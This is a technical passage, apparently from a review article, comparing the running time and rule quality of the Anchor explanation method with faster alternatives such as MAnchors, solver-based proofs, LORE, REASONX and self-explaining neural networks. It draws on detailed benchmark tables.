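Llama 3 8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and YOLOv8 is an image-recognition network. At the average speed for Llama, explaining all 2,100 reviews one after another would take about 300 hours.

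Anchors for the random forest that predicts incomes took 47 times as long to compute as those for the boosted trees, although both models used the same data. A slower model, longer rules and candidate rules with more similar precision could each contribute to this difference, and average times alone can't separate their effects.

Running times also vary widely around the averages. The 95% confidence interval for Llama is plus or minus 90.80 seconds. If this reflects variation among the 2,100 explanations, the standard deviation is about 2,100 seconds, four times the average, so some explanations must have taken far longer than nine minutes. Yu and colleagues mention that a single explanation can take several hours in certain settings.

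Anchor might have been slower still at its usual settings. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 and describe this as Anchor's default, but the 2018 paper used 0.05, and Seldon's *anchor tabular*, a reference page for the alibi library, lists a default of 0.1. By the formula above, confirming a rule takes 4.5 times as many samples at 0.1 as at 0.6. Changing δ affects comparisons between candidates much less, because δ is only one part of a larger logarithm there.

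### Reusing earlier rules

Ordinary Anchor starts every explanation from the empty rule, even if it has just explained a similar input. MAnchors keeps a memory of earlier inputs, each with a partial rule from its search, and uses them to skip some of the rounds:

1. It converts the new input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for the most similar input in memory.
2. If the similarity is below 0.6, it runs ordinary Anchor. It then stores the input with a partial rule that reached a precision of 80% on the way to the final one.
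3. If the similarity is at least 0.6, it takes the stored partial rule and replaces each condition with the most similar feature of the new input.
4. It draws a small sample to find replaced conditions that contribute little, and removes them. Then it continues Anchor's usual search from this rule until the precision reaches 95%.

For example, the anchor for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" is the word "best". A later text, "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", doesn't contain "best", but "nice" has a similar meaning and can take its place. For images, the method matches superpixels that look alike, such as the ears of two cats.

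The method stores partial rules because they are general enough to apply to many inputs, whereas a finished anchor may apply to very few. In our example with 12 features, suppose five of a rule's eight conditions come from memory. The search then needs three more rounds with 18 candidates in total, so the number of queries falls from 13,600 to 3,600, plus a few for the small sample.

The replacement step looks questionable for tables. Yu and colleagues measure similarity by the difference between two numbers, and their pseudo-code compares a stored value with the values of all the new input's features. Followed literally, it could replace a condition about an age of 38 with one about 38 working hours. The small sample in the fourth step should catch many such errors, but each one still reduces the time saved.

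### Speed-ups and their price

MAnchors was faster in every test. Yu and colleagues later added tests on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using film reviews from the SST-2 dataset and news articles from AG News. The last column of the table is our calculation of what the speed-up would be if running time were exactly proportional to the number of samples.

| Data and model | Anchor (seconds) | MAnchors (seconds) | Speed-up | Reduction in samples | Speed-up from fewer samples alone |
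|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 46% | 1.85 |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87 | 51% | 2.04 |
| Income, random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11 | 54% | 2.17 |
| Reviews, random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69 | 32% | 1.47 |
| Reviews, Llama 3 8B | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74 | 87% | 7.69 |
| Photographs, YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92 | 47% | 1.89 |
| SST-2, Gemma-2-2B | 269.96 | 59.17 | 4.56 | 78% | 4.55 |
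| AG News, Gemma-2-2B | 259.31 | 88.96 | 2.91 | 66% | 2.94 |

The measured speed-ups are close to those in the last column, which supports the assumption that sampling takes up nearly all of Anchor's time. Looking up similar inputs added very little time, and average memory use rose only from 276.81 to 279.97 MB.

The reason Llama gained so much more than the other models is less clear. Yu and colleagues suggest that sampling takes up a smaller share of the time for faster models, and that small datasets leave less time for the memory to become useful. But the number of samples also fell much less for the faster models, and their speed-ups were about as large as that smaller reduction allows. Dataset size can't explain the difference between Llama and the random forest for reviews either, because both models classified the same 2,100 texts.

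The speedup lowers the quality of the rules. For Llama, the average number of conditions rose from 4.34 to 5.39, and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The confidence intervals overlap for coverage but not for length, so the fall in coverage may be due to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower quality to stored rules from insufficiently similar inputs, which contribute poorly matched conditions, so the search has to add more to reach the threshold. Apart from the initial small sample, nothing removes the poorly matched conditions, so MAnchors can pad rules in a way that ordinary Anchor doesn't.

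The rules were longer partly because Yu and colleagues chose the fastest settings that kept the average increase in length below 25% and the average loss of coverage below 10%. The increase in length for Llama was 24%. With Gemma, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on SST-2, a loss of almost a quarter, but only from 0.50 to 0.48 on AG News. The researchers call these changes modest. Users can require greater similarity before reusing a rule, but the memory then takes longer to become useful.

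The precision of the rules hardly changed, because the search continues until they reach the same threshold. But MAnchors samples from the same kind of perturbation distribution as Anchor, so its rules are no more reliable under other distributions. It also doesn't help a user who needs only one explanation. In the tests, the memory took up to 100 inputs per category to become fully effective, although a company could fill it in advance.

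### Looser settings and parallel queries

Most of Anchor's settings can be changed to save time at some loss of quality. A lower precision threshold lets the search stop after fewer rounds, but the rule may have more exceptions. A larger tolerance ε ends comparisons between similar candidates sooner, at the risk of keeping a worse one. A larger δ also saves time but makes either kind of error more likely. Dividing an image into fewer superpixels leaves fewer candidates but gives a coarser explanation.

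Running queries in parallel doesn't affect the quality of the rules. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular_distributed* does this for tables by spreading the sampling over several processor cores, with two as the default. The gain is limited because KL-LUCB needs the results of one step before it can choose the candidates for the next. It draws samples for only two candidates per step, and the code sends one request for each, so a third core would be idle for most of the search.

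Goerke and Lang suggest using bandit algorithms that sample many candidates at once, such as BatchSAR, which would make better use of additional cores. Drawing larger batches could also help. A graphics processor may take little longer for 1,000 inputs than for 100, but the larger batch wastes queries when 100 would have been enough. If a provider charges for each query, running queries in parallel doesn't reduce the bill.

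### Explaining a whole dataset

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) identifies the words that matter most to a model across thousands of texts by checking which single words in each text qualify as anchors and combining the results. Running the published Anchor software on 10,000 texts took almost two days. Improving only the code reduced this to a little over an hour, so a long running time may be due as much to the software as to the method.

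Mor and colleagues then made the computation up to 30 times faster with several shortcuts:

- They raised δ, since an occasional error about one text matters little in a total over thousands.
- They lowered the precision threshold for words that had often been anchors in earlier texts, in some cases to as little as 0.55.
- They skipped words that could no longer reach the top 20 even if they were anchors in every remaining text, which saved 30% to 40% of the time.
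- They had a language model suggest 50 replacements for each masked word instead of 500.
- They left out very common words such as "the", and words that occurred fewer than five times.

The researchers measured quality by removing the top 20 words from the texts one after another and recording how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. A larger fall means the list contains more influential words. Raising δ saved time and usually improved the list. Using fewer replacements also improved it, while lowering the precision threshold reduced its quality the most. The lists with and without shortcuts generally shared about 80% of their words. The paper is inconsistent about the combined effect of all the shortcuts, calling it generally harmless in one place and generally a loss of quality in another.

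These savings don't carry over to individual explanations. A word that keeps the prediction in only 55% of samples may be useful evidence in a ranking, but it would be a poor anchor for a single text. Mor and colleagues also considered only single words, which limits the search to one round. They left combinations to future work because there are so many more candidates.

### Explaining a cheaper model instead

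If queries to a model are expensive, one can run the explainer on a cheaper model that behaves similarly. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that also queries the model. They put the cost of explaining 50 predictions of GPT-4o, a commercial language model, at more than 100 dollars with 1,000 queries per explanation.

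Their method first checks, on up to 50 inputs, whether explanations of the cheap model describe the expensive one well enough on average. It then uses the cheap model only for inputs on which both models make the same prediction. Liu and colleagues report that these explanations were over 90% as faithful as explanations of the expensive model, at about 11% of the cost.

They did not test Anchor, and Anchor's guarantee would apply only to the faster model. If the two models disagree on 10% of the inputs that a rule covers, a rule with a precision of 95% for the faster model could have a precision of only 85% for the slower one. To address this, a user could search with the faster model and then test the finished rule on the slower one.

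Such a test needs far fewer queries than a search, but there is a minimum. If a rule's precision were exactly 95%, the chance that every random sample kept the prediction would be 5.1% with 58 samples and 4.8% with 59. So even for a rule without exceptions, someone who can only query the model needs at least 59 samples to show, with at most a 5% risk of error, that its precision is above 95%.

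## How does Anchor's running time compare with that of methods that read the model?

The minimum of 59 samples applies to methods that use no knowledge of how the model works. With some knowledge of the model's structure, a little arithmetic or two model queries can be enough to prove that a rule has no exceptions. Such proofs are quick for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers. They are usually practical for random forests, but for neural networks they can take longer than Anchor.

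Most of the comparisons come from Marques-Silva and his co-authors, who develop the competing methods. Most of these methods compute abductive explanations, which allow no exceptions, so their task isn't quite the same as Anchor's.

### Decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers

On decision trees, the path-based procedure took at most 0.01 seconds on average, while Anchor's averages ranged from about one second to almost 14 minutes. The procedure is fast because it counts inputs path by path. It also accepts a 95% threshold, which makes its task the closest match to Anchor's.

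In a naive Bayes classifier, each feature adds to the score of a class independently of the others. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* illustrates how this helps explain a model that predicts whether a radio listener is young or old. The listener likes the first and third of four stations and dislikes the other two. The model predicts "young", which scores 2.56 higher than "old". The table shows how far this lead could fall if the listener changed their opinion of one station.

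| Station | Listener's opinion | Largest possible fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| First | likes | 6.43 |
| Second | dislikes | 5.90 |
| Third | likes | 0.00 |
| Fourth | dislikes | 2.49 |

The third station can't reduce the lead, because liking it already counts against "young". A rule guarantees the prediction exactly when

sum of the possible falls for all features outside the rule < lead

Leaving out the third and fourth stations could subtract 2.49, which is less than 2.56. Leaving out either of the others as well would subtract too much, so the explanation is that the listener likes the first station and dislikes the second.

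The same method works for any linear classifier with two classes. It sorts the features by their possible fall and keeps those with the largest falls until the possible falls of the rest add up to less than the lead. This gives the smallest possible explanation, because replacing a kept feature with one further down the list could only weaken the guarantee. Sorting n features takes time proportional to n × log(n).

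The program that reads the model took at most a few tens of microseconds per explanation. Anchor took 1.55 seconds on average, which is tens of thousands of times slower, and SHAP took 99.58 seconds. The program also listed up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 instances from 37 datasets, and never took more than 12 seconds per instance.

Anchor's search may reach nearly the same result as the exact method. For a linear text classifier, Lopardo and colleagues' idealised Anchor picks words in nearly the same order as the exact method, which finds the order by sorting. Anchor has to estimate this order from samples, even though the model's weights already determine it.

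Methods that read the weights aren't always fast, though. An earlier exact program, STEP, first translates the whole classifier into a decision diagram. With limits of two hours and 32 GB of memory, it finished this step for only 9 of the 37 classifiers, taking between 1 and 4,300 seconds each. STEP accepts only yes/no features, so the researchers had to split each categorical feature into several, which may have made its task harder.

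The sorting method doesn't allow exceptions. With a threshold such as 95%, a program also has to count the inputs for which the falls add up to more than the lead. Izza and colleagues show that one can find an explanation for naive Bayes in pseudo-polynomial time if one checks only whether each feature can be dropped by itself. Pseudo-polynomial time also depends on the size of the numbers involved, so it stays short if the weights are rounded to fairly small whole numbers.

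### Monotonic classifiers

A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature's value can never lower the predicted class. Our loan model is an example, since neither a high income nor a clean record ever counts against an applicant. Written as a formula, with the classes ranked from lowest to highest, the condition is

if aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i, then f(a) ≤ f(b)

This means two queries are enough to check a rule, even one that covers billions of inputs. Of the inputs that satisfy the rule, one query tests the one with the lowest possible value for every free feature, and the other tests the one with the highest. If the model puts both in the same class, it must put every input between them in that class too, so the rule has no exceptions.

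In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) turn this check into a method for finding abductive explanations. They demonstrate it on a model that grades students. The score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional research project. Marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. The example student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project, which gives a score of 9.5 and an A.

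The method frees one mark at a time and puts it back if the two extreme inputs get different grades:

| Mark to be freed | Grade with lowest values | Grade with highest values | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | keep |
| Exam | E | A | keep |
| Homework | A | A | leave out |
| Project | A | A | leave out |

The explanation is that the student got 10 in both the quiz and the exam. Finding it took eight queries, two per feature.

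Like Anchor, this method is model-agnostic, but it relies on knowing that the model is monotonic. This suggests that Anchor needs thousands of queries because it makes no assumptions about the model, not simply because it lacks access to the model's structure.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with Anchor on two small datasets, one about companies' bankruptcy risk and the other, Pima, about diabetes. They used a monotonic decision tree as the model for the bankruptcy data and a monotonic ensemble of trees for Pima.

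| Average per explanation | Bankruptcy, Anchor | Bankruptcy, exact method | Pima, Anchor | Pima, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model queries | 1,217 | 24 | 2,967 | 16 |
| Time (seconds) | 0.11 | 0.009 | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| Conditions | 2.18 | 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

On the bankruptcy data, 64.1% of the anchors had at least one exception, compared with 18.8% on Pima. The exact explanations had none and were about as short, so the guarantee didn't require longer rules here. It may have required narrower rules, because a condition that fixes an exact value covers fewer inputs than one that allows an interval. The comparison doesn't include coverage, so it can't show whether the rules were narrower.

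The exact method used 51 and 185 times fewer queries than Anchor, but it was only about 12 and 6 times faster. This is probably because Anchor sends its queries in large batches, while the exact method has to see each answer before it can choose the next pair of inputs. On Pima, Anchor averaged about 4 milliseconds per query and the exact method more than 100. A user who pays for each query would still benefit from the full reduction in queries.

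The number of queries would also matter with a slow model that runs little faster when queries are batched. On a neural network that predicts cars' fuel consumption, the exact method took about 45 seconds per explanation, almost all of it spent running the model. Marques-Silva and colleagues didn't run Anchor on this network because they expected it to take too long. If Anchor needed 51 to 185 times as many queries as the exact method and batching saved no time, a single anchor would take from about 38 minutes to more than two hours.

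The method has two main restrictions. The model must be monotonic in every feature, so the method wouldn't work for a loan model that favours middle-aged applicants over both younger and older ones. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also notes that the guarantee of a short running time assumes the model computes its predictions quickly.

### Random forests: proofs

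Each tree in a random forest is easy to analyse, but the whole forest is not, because a counterexample has to change enough of the trees' votes at the same time. The trees share features, so a value that changes one tree's vote also affects others. A forest of 100 trees with 30 leaves each has 30¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most combinations include leaves with contradictory conditions.

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows that a method that explains every random forest quickly is unlikely to exist. The proof uses the fact that a forest can imitate any formula made of groups of conditions joined by "or", such as "A and B, or C and D". For this formula, one tree votes yes if A and B are true, a second votes yes if C and D are true, and a third always votes yes, so the majority votes yes exactly when at least one pair is true. A formula with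 n groups needs one tree for each group and n − 1 trees that always vote yes. Explaining forests is therefore at least as hard as explaining such formulas, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case.

In practice, a solver often succeeds. Izza and Marques-Silva translate each path into an implication, such as "if these conditions hold, tree 7 votes for class 2", and add the requirement that another class wins the vote. Because votes are whole numbers, the translation needs only true/false variables, and a SAT solver, a program for such formulas, can handle it. Boosted trees add up decimal scores, so their translation also needs arithmetic. An arithmetic version for random forests was about as slow as the solver for boosted trees, and that solver often took longer than Anchor.

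The researchers trained forests of 100 trees, with depths between 3 and 8, on 32 datasets and explained 8,746 instances. The solver was faster than Anchor for 96% of the instances, and Anchor's average time was 14.22 times the solver's. The table shows seven of the datasets, with times in seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Nodes in forest | Solver, average | Solver, longest | Anchor, average | Instances where solver was faster |
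|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banknote | 4 | 2 | 2,772 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 100% |
| ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 2,096 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 12.43 | 100% |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 2,614 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 23.02 | 100% |
| texture | 40 | 11 | 5,724 | 0.93 | 3.24 | 28.13 | 100% |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 2.78 | 14.64 | 28.15 | 100% |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 10,176 | 1.15 | 4.52 | 1.67 | 66% |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 1.61 | 6.91 | 2.48 | 70% |

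Anchor took longest on datasets with many features, as its running-time model predicts, while the solver took longest on those with many classes, which also had larger forests. On vowel and letter, which have few features but many classes, Anchor was faster for about a third of the instances. It could be faster more often with even larger forests.

The forests also differed from those that many people use. The researchers trained them with scikit-learn, which normally combines the trees' probability estimates. They changed it to count votes, because their translation depends on voting, and left out categorical features.

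These comparisons cover only running times, not explanations. Guaranteed rules for random forests can be several times as long as anchors, so proving them quickly is of little benefit to a user who wants a short rule and accepts exceptions.

### Random forests: rules from common paths

Some methods read the trees without proving that the rule always holds. *CHIRPS* (Hatwell, Gaber and Azad, 2020) starts with the instance's decision path in each tree that voted for the winning class. It finds conditions that occur often in these paths, builds a rule from the most influential ones, and estimates the rule's precision and coverage on the training data. This is closer to Anchor's task than a proof is, since the rule may have exceptions. It also takes less computation than a proof, because the method uses one path per tree and doesn't have to check how other inputs might change the votes.

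*Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (2021), by the developers of the rival method LionForests, objects that CHIRPS has no strict requirement for how many paths its rule must cover, so nothing ensures that the trees behind the rule still form a majority. The paper claims that LionForests always gives valid rules and needs little computation compared with Anchor.

*Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest* (2022), which extends LionForests to models that predict several labels at once, compares it with CHIRPS and Anchor. Anchor took considerably longer than LionForests and CHIRPS, which both read the trees and took about the same time. LionForests had perfect precision, Anchor was second, and CHIRPS was slightly behind Anchor. CHIRPS had the highest coverage on every dataset.

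CHIRPS was slightly less precise than Anchor, but it was faster and had higher coverage. This ranking is fairly credible because the researchers were promoting neither method. In their example, CHIRPS failed on one of the predicted labels, returning an empty rule, and Anchor's longer rules had a few errors.

### Neural networks

The largest differences in running time come from a method that builds the explanation into the model. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* uses networks that predict the next step in a process, such as the handling of a loan application. The network also gives every input value a score between 0 and 1, and the values that score above 0.5 form the explanation.

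To train it, the researchers run each example through the network twice. In the second run, they keep the values in the explanation and replace all others with random ones. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × change in the prediction + ξ × size of the explanation

The prediction error here includes the error on a second output, the time of the next step. With a small ξ, explanations are longer but more of them are sufficient. Once the network is trained, producing an explanation takes no longer than making a prediction.

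The table compares these networks with Anchor, which explained ordinary networks trained on the same data. We calculated the number of input values from the length of the longest case and the number of features per step. The ranges cover two ways of choosing ξ.

| Data | Input values | Anchor runs finished in 600 seconds | Sufficient, of finished anchors | Sufficient, of all Anchor runs | Sufficient, self-explaining | Anchor time (seconds) | Self-explaining time (milliseconds) |
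|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan offers | 65 | 100% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 67.4–80.8% | 17.96 | 0.4 |
| Helpdesk | 285 | 95.3% | 16.5% | 15.7% | 41.4–73.7% | 80.57 | 0.8 |
| Loan applications | 814 | 25.6% | 16.2% | 4.2% | 63.5% | 290.79 | 3.5 |
| IT incidents | 2,214 | 4.3% | 52.2% | 2.2% | 48.0–60.6% | 31.10 | 5.0–5.3 |

By these averages, the self-explaining networks were about 6,000 to 100,000 times faster than Anchor. The true gap is probably larger, because Anchor's averages seem to leave out the runs that hit the 600-second limit. For IT incidents, almost 96% of the runs hit that limit, so an average that included them would be at least 570 seconds instead of 31.

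The claim that fewer than 20% of anchors were sufficient holds for all four datasets only if unfinished runs count as failures. Of the few anchors that Anchor completed for IT incidents, about half were sufficient, much the same as for the self-explaining network. The researchers tested sufficiency by giving the other features uniformly random values instead of using a solver, so an explanation that passed may still have exceptions, and one that failed may be precise under the distribution that Anchor sampled from.

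The table also leaves out the time needed to train the self-explaining networks. For each dataset, the researchers tried 30 combinations of training settings. If that took ten hours in total, Anchor could produce about 450 helpdesk explanations in the same time. Accuracy also fell from 75.5% to about 72% for loan offers, but rose from 66.9% to between 73% and 80% for the helpdesk. Above all, the method can't explain a network that a company already uses, because the new network is a different model and may make different predictions.

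For an existing neural network, the alternative is a solver, which reads the model and can be slower than querying it. In many networks, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input. Fifty neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations of states, and the solver has to rule out every one that could lead to a counterexample. It can discard many at once, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Even Narodytska and colleagues' small recidivism network needed a formula with 75,000 variables, compared with about 45,000 for the 100-tree vowel forest.

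In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Anchor was faster than the method that proved its own explanations sufficient. Approximate verifiers save time, but if their bounds are too loose to show that a feature is unnecessary, the feature stays in the explanation, which can then be longer than necessary.

None of these networks is close in size to Llama 3 8B. Anchor was slow on that model but still usable, because it uses only the model's predictions.

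### Times by type of model

The experiments in this table used different computers and datasets, so the times are comparable only within a row. The last column shows where the two methods had different tasks or explained different models.

| Model | Growth in cost of the other method | Its time per explanation | Anchor's time | Differences within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial in the size of the tree | At most 0.01 seconds | 0.96 to 835 seconds | Same trees and threshold, but half of Anchor's runs used another distribution |
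| Naive Bayes | n × log(n) for n features | Tens of microseconds | 1.55 seconds | The other method allows no exceptions |
| Monotonic classifier | Two model queries per feature | 0.009 and 1.8 seconds | 0.11 and 11.2 seconds | The other method allows no exceptions |
| Boosted trees | Can be exponential | 0.12 to 8.26 seconds | 0.10 to 0.39 seconds | The other method allows no exceptions and starts from Anchor's rule |
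| Random forest, with solver | Can be exponential | Under 1 second on 29 of 32 datasets | 14 times as long on average | The other method allows no exceptions |
| Neural network, self-explaining | One run of the network, after training | 0.0004 to 0.005 seconds | 18 to 291 seconds, probably finished runs only | Different models; training time not included |

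## Do other model-agnostic rule explainers avoid these limits?

Someone who can only query a model can't use the faster methods that read its internals, but they can use query-based explainers other than Anchor. Some fit a decision tree to the model's answers and take the rule from the tree. Others keep a step-by-step search but choose conditions differently, or replace the conditions with a few weights.

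### A tree fitted around the instance

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, a method for tabular data and models with two classes. It works in four steps:

1. It creates 1,000 altered versions of the instance, aiming for 500 that keep the prediction and 500 that change it.
2. It fits a decision tree to these inputs, with the model's predictions as labels.
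3. It follows the instance through the tree and turns the decision path into a rule.
4. It searches the tree for paths to the opposite prediction and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the instance fails.

The last step also lists changes that should reverse the prediction, which Anchor doesn't do. In one example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. The rule is that the applicant is at most 25, works as a clerk and earns at most 900. An income above 900 or a different job would reverse the tree's decision.

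LORE creates the altered inputs with a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the instance, and in each of ten generations it swaps values between pairs of inputs, replaces some values with random ones, and favours the inputs with the highest scores. For the half that should keep the prediction, the score is

score(z) = (1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0) + (1 − distance from z to x) − (1 if z = x, otherwise 0)

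An altered input at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9 if it keeps the prediction and 0.9 if it doesn't, while an unchanged copy scores 1. The other half uses the same formula but rewards a changed prediction. Together, the halves concentrate the inputs near the model's decision boundary.

LORE avoids Anchor's fixed intervals because its tree learner sets its own thresholds. In the earlier age example, the model predicts yes up to age 40, and Anchor's best available condition, "at most 48", has a precision of 76%. If LORE's closest inputs on either side of the boundary have ages 39 and 43, a tree learner will typically split halfway between them, at 41. The rule "at most 41" has a precision of 96% for the same population.

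Every input that satisfies the rule reaches the same leaf, so the rule is exact for the tree but not for the model that the tree imitates. Across three datasets and three types of model, the tree and the model gave different predictions for the explained instance in about 4% of cases. In those cases, the rule explained a prediction that the model hadn't made, which can't happen with Anchor. The changes LORE suggested to reverse the tree's prediction were much less reliable. After those changes, the model's prediction matched the tree's only 59% of the time.

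A balanced sample also makes some rules look more precise than they are. Suppose a model predicts fraud for 1% of inputs, and 95% of the altered inputs that satisfy a LORE rule get that prediction. If half the sample is predicted to be fraud, the rule multiplies the odds of that prediction by 19, from 1:1 to 19:1. If it did the same in the whole population, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 19:99, a precision of only 16%. LORE has no precision threshold to catch this, though a user could test the finished rule on other inputs.

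Guidotti and colleagues found that LORE had similar precision to Anchor and consistently higher coverage. However, they measured precision on the altered inputs that LORE had used to fit its tree, rather than on a separate test set, which gave LORE an advantage. Their stability test doesn't have this problem. They explained each instance ten times and used Jaccard similarity to measure how far the sets of features agreed. The table gives the averages for two of the three types of model.

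| Dataset | Neural network, LORE | Neural network, Anchor | Support vector machine, LORE | Support vector machine, Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| compas | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| adult | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

A similarity of 0.32 is slightly lower than the similarity between two four-feature rules that share only two features. Anchor's choice of features on the german data therefore depended heavily on chance. On compas, the two methods were about equally stable.

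LORE doesn't necessarily need fewer model queries than Anchor. Its ten generations of 1,000 inputs can take up to 10,000 queries, however short the rule is. In our earlier illustration with 12 features, Anchor needed 4,600 queries for a rule with two conditions and 13,600 for one with eight. At 10,000 queries, LORE would use fewer than Anchor only for the longer rule.

### One tree for the whole model

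If one decision tree approximates the model well everywhere, it can be fitted once and used for every explanation. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that can work this way. (Ruggieri and Turini also helped develop LORE.) The tool translates a decision tree into linear constraints, so users can add their own conditions, such as that a person's age must not change, or ask about a person whose details are only partly known.

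State and colleagues compared REASONX's rules with Anchor's for 100 people from the adult dataset. The model was a set of boosted trees, and REASONX used a single tree fitted to the model's predictions. The table gives averages for trees with a maximum depth of 3 and 5.

| Method | Precision threshold | People with a rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
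| Anchor | 80% | 100% | 1.62 | 88.7% | 23.4% | 0.293 |
| Anchor | 90% | 100% | 1.72 | 89.3% | 22.5% | 0.294 |
| Anchor | 95% | 100% | 2.66 | 93.0% | 17.4% | 0.303 |
| REASONX, depth 3 | 80% | 81% | 2.98 | 96.4% | 60.7% | 0.015 |
| REASONX, depth 3 | 90% | 76% | 2.97 | 97.4% | 64.5% | 0.009 |
| REASONX, depth 3 | 95% | 70% | 2.97 | 97.9% | 69.4% | 0.009 |
| REASONX, depth 5 | 80% | 92% | 4.17 | 96.7% | 51.1% | 0.016 |
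| REASONX, depth 5 | 90% | 81% | 4.06 | 98.5% | 56.7% | 0.011 |
| REASONX, depth 5 | 95% | 76% | 4.00 | 98.8% | 60.2% | 0.010 |

REASONX was 18 to 34 times faster, but these times leave out the initial work. By our calculation from the size of the dataset, the researchers first had to label about 10,000 people with the model's predictions to fit the tree. Two short anchors in the illustration above need roughly as many predictions, so REASONX soon saves work overall if many people need explanations.

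Anchor's rules were shorter than REASONX's, and it returned one for every person. REASONX returns nothing if its tree disagrees with the model about the person or if the rule's confidence is below the threshold. This can be an advantage, because some of Anchor's rules missed the precision threshold and so were not valid anchors. At thresholds of 90% and 95%, the average precision reported by Anchor's own software was below the threshold.

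REASONX gave no rule to people for whom its tree was unsure, so its averages are for an easier group. This can't explain its higher coverage, because even if every missing rule counts as covering nobody, average coverage is at least 45%, about twice Anchor's best figure. The rules are broad because they aren't tailored to individuals. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so the 81 people who received a rule at the lowest threshold shared at most eight different rules.

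Rules from a tree can also contain unneeded conditions. A tree learner may split a branch into two leaves with the same prediction because one is purer, and the condition for that split then appears in the rule. State and colleagues chose not to remove such conditions. They argue that an instance can have several minimal explanations, that these are generally hard to compute, and that a minimal rule may no longer be minimal once a user adds constraints. The computational difficulty matters little for a small tree that tests one feature at a time, since Izza and colleagues' path-based procedure shortened such rules in at most 0.01 seconds.

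State and colleagues also tested REASONX with a separate tree for each person, though they didn't compare this version with Anchor. On the adult dataset, the average rule shrank from 2.98 conditions to 1.27. They take this as evidence that the model's boundary is simpler near an individual. But the altered inputs for these trees differed only in continuous features, such as age and working hours. Race, sex, education and type of employer stayed fixed, so they couldn't appear in a rule, however much they mattered to the model. Each tree also needed its own sample of 10,000 inputs, so a user would lose the saving from a shared tree.

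### Repairing Anchor's search

Some of Anchor's faults have simpler fixes that keep most of the method. The version that learns its intervals should help with models like the one for age. Lopardo and colleagues' example of the repeated word also suggests changing the text sampler to remove all copies of a word together, as LIME's does. With five copies of "very", the rule "good" would then have a precision of 50% in the samples instead of 96.9%, so Anchor would have to add "very" to the rule.

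To shorten padded rules, an explainer would need to try removing each condition after the search. In the earlier example with twelve irrelevant features, a search that keeps one candidate ends with 14 conditions, although two are enough. At 200 samples per candidate, that search takes about 21,000 queries. Testing the removal of each condition with 100 samples would add only 1,400 queries and would very probably leave just the two relevant conditions. Removing conditions can't repair a rule that is already too imprecise, and it doesn't change the distribution for which the precision holds.

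### A search with a proof about length

Like Anchor, the algorithm in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) adds one feature at a time. It picks the feature that does most to make the model's predictions stable, whereas Anchor picks the condition that gives the highest precision.

To measure stability, it draws a random input, replaces each feature with a random value with a small probability p, and checks whether the prediction changes. The noise sensitivity of the model, written NS(f), is the probability that it does. The score of feature i is

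score(i) = NS(f) − average of NS(f with i fixed to yes) and NS(f with i fixed to no)

In the earlier model, which outputs yes if exactly one of A and B is true, regardless of C, each feature flips with a probability of 0.1 when p is 0.2. The prediction changes if exactly one of A and B flips, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If A is fixed, only B can change the prediction, and the probability falls to 0.1. A and B therefore each score 0.08, and C scores 0. Anchor can't distinguish the three features in its first round. Blanc and colleagues use the same kind of model to show that Anchor may add every irrelevant feature, and they note that its beam search fails on similar examples.

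After picking a feature, the algorithm fixes it at the instance's value and repeats the calculation. These choices define a decision tree for the whole model, but the algorithm never builds it. A full tree of depth 30 would have over a billion leaves, whereas following one instance takes only 30 steps. Finally, the algorithm estimates the rule's precision from samples and returns no rule if the precision is too low.

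Blanc and colleagues prove that, for at least a 1 − δ share of instances, this method gives a rule with a precision of at least 1 − ε. The rule's length is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average length of the model's shortest exception-free rules. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so adding thousands of irrelevant features doesn't raise it. The number of queries is also polynomial, but it grows with the number of features.

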